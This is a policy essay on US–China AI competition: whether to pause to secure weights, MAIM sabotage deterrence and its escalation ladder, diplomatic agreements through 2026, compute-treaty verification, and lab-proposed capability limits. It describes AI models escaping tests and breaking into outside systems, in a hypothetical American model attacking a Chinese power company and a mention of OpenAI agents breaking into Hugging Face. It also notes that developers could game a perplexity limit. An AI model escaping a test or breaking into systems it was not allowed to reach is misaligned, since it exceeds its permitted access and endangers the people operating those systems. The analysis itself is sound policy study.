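The two arguments are partly about different secrets. A company can guard its weights and methods while publishing what its models can do and how they performed in safety tests. That would keep theft from undermining a pause and leave Beijing with less to guess about. It would not reassure a Chinese government that fears the capability itself, and if spying no longer worked, such a government might more seriously consider using force.

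### Two months of security work

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its foreign rival, but its best model is poorly protected. The laboratory can keep improving the model, or pause for two months to secure it. Assume that the rival keeps its pace, that a theft would erase the whole lead, that nobody steals the model during the two months, and that the finished defences stop every later attempt.

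| Choice | Lead if nobody steals the model | Lead after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6 months | None |
| Secure the model | 4 months | Does not arise, unless the defences fail |

If the chance of theft without the extra security is *q*, carrying on gives an average lead of 6 × (1 − *q*) months. Securing the model gives four. The choices are equal when

6 × (1 − *q*) = 4, so *q* = 1/3.

The laboratory should do the security work if it thinks the chance of theft is above one in three. Other assumptions move that figure a good deal:

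| Change to the assumptions | Chance of theft at which the choices are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The defences only halve the chance of theft | 50% |
| The lead is four months instead of six | 50% |
| A theft still leaves a lead of two months | 50% |
| A theft is as bad as being two months behind | 25% |
| The security work costs one month | 17% |
| The lead is 12 months | 17% |

A bigger lead makes security more worthwhile, because there is more to lose. The security work may also shorten the lead by less than two months if the rival depends on copying and has less new material to copy in the meantime. Defences that still work for the next model provide their benefit twice, though any lasting slowdown in research offsets some of it.

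Outsiders don't know the chance of theft. It could exceed one in three even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Four independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. That seems plausible for a company at level 3 facing a determined state. But such a company could not reach level 5 in two months, so it should not assume that its new defences would stop every attacker.

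The calculation changes if the nearest competitor is another American company only a month behind. Two months of security work would then put the laboratory a month behind that company, even if it kept its lead over China. The work might therefore hurt the company even if it benefited the country. Requiring every leading American developer to do this work would remove most of that disadvantage, and the minimum standards due under the White House accord would be an obvious place for such a rule.

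## Whether the rivals can restrain each other, by threat or by agreement

Strong security can protect an American lead, but it does not stop a Chinese developer from building a dangerous model of its own. To hold each other back, the two governments would have to threaten one another's projects or agree on limits.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, argued that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. If each government expects this, neither has much to gain from trying to reach superintelligence alone. The three writers called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Two months earlier, Wang had taken out his advertisement telling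 Trump to win the "AI War".

Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not have to admit the sabotage, because a developer that expects its training runs to fail has a reason to hold back even if it does not know who is responsible.

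Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists what China might do to a leading American project, starting with the mildest steps:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- assassinations of leading researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States

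China would probably start with the mild steps and go further only if the project continued, which would give Washington several chances to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do serious damage to a rival's AI projects today. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. At that point a lead of months could become an enormous advantage, and people would have the least control over the result.

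### Seeing the bid in time

To stop a rival's project by sabotage, a government has to discover it, decide to act and succeed, all before the new system can protect its owner. If each step independently has an 80% chance, the chance of stopping the project is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Whether that is enough to deter a state depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the state gains from a successful bid, and *C* what it loses if its rival wrecks the bid, both compared with holding back. If the chance of being stopped is *d*, a bid is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dC* on average. Holding back is better only when

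*d* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

| Gain from success, compared with the cost of being stopped | Chance of being stopped that deters a bid |
|---|---|
| Equal | Above 50% |
| 4 times as large | Above 80% |
| 9 times as large | Above 90% |
| 99 times as large | Above 99% |

This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, because they also believe that winning the race would bring world dominance. Sabotage that works half the time would deter a state only if being stopped is about as bad as winning is good, for instance because it could lead to a major war.

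Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a similar objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by going ahead. In the formula, *C* is then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage deters. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state goes ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and it might choose less alarming methods.

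MAIM depends on spying, so it conflicts with the case for strong security. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race not pursue security level 5, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and cyberattacks remain effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. OpenAI and Anthropic are still vulnerable to skilled state hackers, so they roughly meet MAIM's requirements without intending to, but they would no longer do so at level 5.

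China might also see the evidence and misread it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, recursive self-improvement could surprise Beijing even if its spies had reported every step.

### Red lines and escalation

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. The worst problem he finds is with the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Developers automate their research gradually, so a rival may never find a clear moment to object. The last stage might also take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years.

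Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. But without inspections, a state can't tell when its rival has crossed the line, so its threat is hard to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no country has taken down the American power grid. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could look like ordinary work inside a data centre.

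Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects and both continue more slowly. That delay would be a partial success for someone who wants more time for safety work.

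The threat could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China would have to weigh the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Rehman and colleagues worry about a premature attack based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that fear alone could lead a government to attack, but one that has prepared sabotage plans and told its rival to expect them will find it easier to act on a bad report.

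Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM correctly describes what would happen. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that Washington then backs down. These figures are one analyst's judgements. Six months is close to the whole American lead, so sabotage that caused such a delay would matter even if it didn't halt development.

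In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a preventive war is unlikely. They think a state is somewhat more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If so, the leader may be more dangerous than the follower, a possibility left out of the usual account of MAIM, which focuses on a frightened follower.

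Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear behind such attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to deter AI-fuelled conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. If a country can survive its rival's success, winning is worth less to the rival, which lowers *G* in the formula. A smaller chance of being stopped is then enough to deter a bid, and the follower has less reason to attack.

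### What the governments have agreed

| Date | Step | What it commits the two countries to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | General cooperation on AI risks |
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans, not AI, decide on using nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | Nothing, since it was only a proposal |
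| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

The countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, even unintentionally. China attended the next summit, in Seoul, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States refused.

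The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

The Lima agreement went further because it ruled out letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Beijing had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months and had not previously been willing to make such a declaration. Outsiders can't check compliance, but neither country gives up much by keeping the promise, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

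China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Washington published its AI Action Plan. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A body with many members from poorer countries would suit China, which offers those countries open models. The Trump administration opposes such arrangements. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

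Bilateral talks have gone better. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the start of "institution-building" a profound but less eye-catching result of the May summit. In September, officials discussed AI during trade talks just before the Washington summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

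At the summit, the governments then created a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the date as November. Neither government appears to have announced that round by early December, so the September talks are the only round clearly on the public record. The next round may have been delayed, or officials may have met without announcing it.

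The public details of the channel for reporting incidents are also incomplete. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan writes that the United States had proposed, before the summit, alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

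Such a channel could be very useful if, for example, an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might take the break-in for deliberate sabotage, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have to answer the call and believe the warning. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications.

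### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the published Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, contains one sentence on AI. In that sentence, which does not mention military decisions, Xi said the countries should coordinate more closely to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to Ng, Trump's opening remarks dealt with trade, farmers, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz.

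The claim of a military agreement comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

The narrower version would let a commander launch an operation and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target, while the broader one would require a person to take part in each decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than requiring a human in every decision. China told the United Nations in 2022 that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has several features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it starts. Both militaries could probably accept the narrower version without changing their plans.

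Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But Beijing could easily have confirmed such a promise in its own account, and Xi's phrase about human control is too general to count as confirmation. Until China publishes the commitment, the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons is firmer.

Trump's vow the same day to block "globalist regulation" makes a worldwide limit on AI development very unlikely while he is in office, but it does not contradict a promise between two presidents, which needs no international body. According to Ng, the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. China describes the September AI talks as part of the trade consultations, so a new trade dispute could interrupt them.

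### What both countries could count

A treaty that limits how fast or how far AI develops would need a quantity that both countries can count, and compute is the usual choice. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, about 32,000 H100 chips would take three months to complete a run of that size, while 1,000 chips would take eight years, so a limit at that level would affect large sites.

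Better methods would weaken a fixed limit on training compute. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a training run in two years would perform as well as one using eight times the compute today. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or also restrict research on better methods.

Negotiators would also need to know how many chips each country has. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 40 times the number needed to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Hidden chips still need power and cooling, which could reveal them, but 32,000 chips would use only about 45 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres.

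A limit on training would also miss the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most, because AI systems doing research use chips to run models as well as to train them. Inspectors would have to distinguish that research from other uses of running models, such as customer service.

Abecassis therefore prefers earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating compute. In November 2025 he and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor groups of more than 16 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about four times the training limit for Kimi K2 Thinking. The treaty would be much easier to monitor than a rule about recursion, but both governments would have to give up models that their companies already sell.

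### Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help a spy or a saboteur. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off prevents many arms agreements. AI adds a further risk, because a visit to a data centre could reveal valuable research methods as well as good places to attack.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one way round this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

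1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips.
2. During training, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, from which nobody can work out the weights themselves.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer supplies a record of the training run, and a computer that both sides trust repeats parts of it to check that the fingerprints match.

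Inspectors would learn how much compute went into a model without seeing the model, and they would not need to check every chip. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random check of 100 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one chip used in that run. The method fails if the chips are not on the register, so smuggling would undermine an arms treaty as well as export controls.

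A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer in Singapore sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
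| Satellites, power use and customs records | Where large data centres probably are | Not what the chips are doing | Usable now |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | The chip has to take part, and China distrusts tracking | Nvidia had built optional software by December 2025 |
| Inspectors and protected whistleblowers | Whether declarations look honest | May expose secrets | Usable soon, if both governments agree |
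| Fingerprints of training | Compute used in a training run | Misses unregistered chips and AI-run research | Research stage |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | What the chips are doing | Owners may tamper with them | Needs years of development and testing |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent layers of checks, using chips, separate monitoring devices and people. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Hendrycks and Khoja called the early work promising in September 2025. By late 2026 the two governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no inspections of AI projects.

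CAISI can already test open-weight Chinese models without anyone's permission, but China cannot do the same with the best American models. Such tests also don't cover models that a company keeps for itself.

Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. This research gives a future president the option of an agreement, and it costs little compared with training a single frontier model.

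### When one side cheats

Inspectors need to catch cheating before it brings a large advantage. If a secret project improves at the pace METR currently measures while everyone else makes no progress, its models can handle tasks 1.2 times as long as its rivals' models can after a month, and 3.2 times as long after six months. Monthly checks might be enough today, but recursive self-improvement would leave inspectors much less time.

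If one country cheats during an agreed pause, the other could resume its own development, withhold chips or, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, threaten sabotage. Resuming is the most believable response because it harms the responding country least. To keep that option open, a country should keep its researchers and data centres ready during the pause, though its rival may read such preparations as a plan to cheat.

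Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would find it hard to agree on terms. If both stopped at the present American level, China would catch up in roughly four to eight months at its recent pace. If both slowed down in proportion, China would have to accept staying behind. An agreement might have to include a trade, such as China accepting limits in return for access to chips or to the benefits of American models.

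### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

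They propose perplexity as the measure, a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next words. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.36. The perplexity is then about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely words.

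Perplexity has some advantages as the measure for an international limit. It is a single number, and anyone with a model's weights can calculate it on text the developer has not seen. American officials could therefore test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help. But different models divide text into tokens differently, so inspectors would first have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character.

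Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argued that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could even train a model to predict text badly while keeping its useful skills. These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure. A limit could also include private tests of what models can do, but inspectors would have to keep the tests secret from the companies and from each other's governments.

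Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's offer binds China. A Chinese laboratory would be bound only if it joined or if Beijing forced it to comply, and nothing suggests that either has happened. American companies have a lead of only months, so they could pause briefly to check a new model without losing it, but longer pauses would need Chinese participation.

China could enforce such a limit by building on its existing security assessments, but it would have to extend them to models that companies use only internally, where an intelligence recursion would begin. The US government would need similar power over American laboratories, because China has little reason to restrict its own companies in return for a promise that OpenAI or Anthropic could later withdraw.
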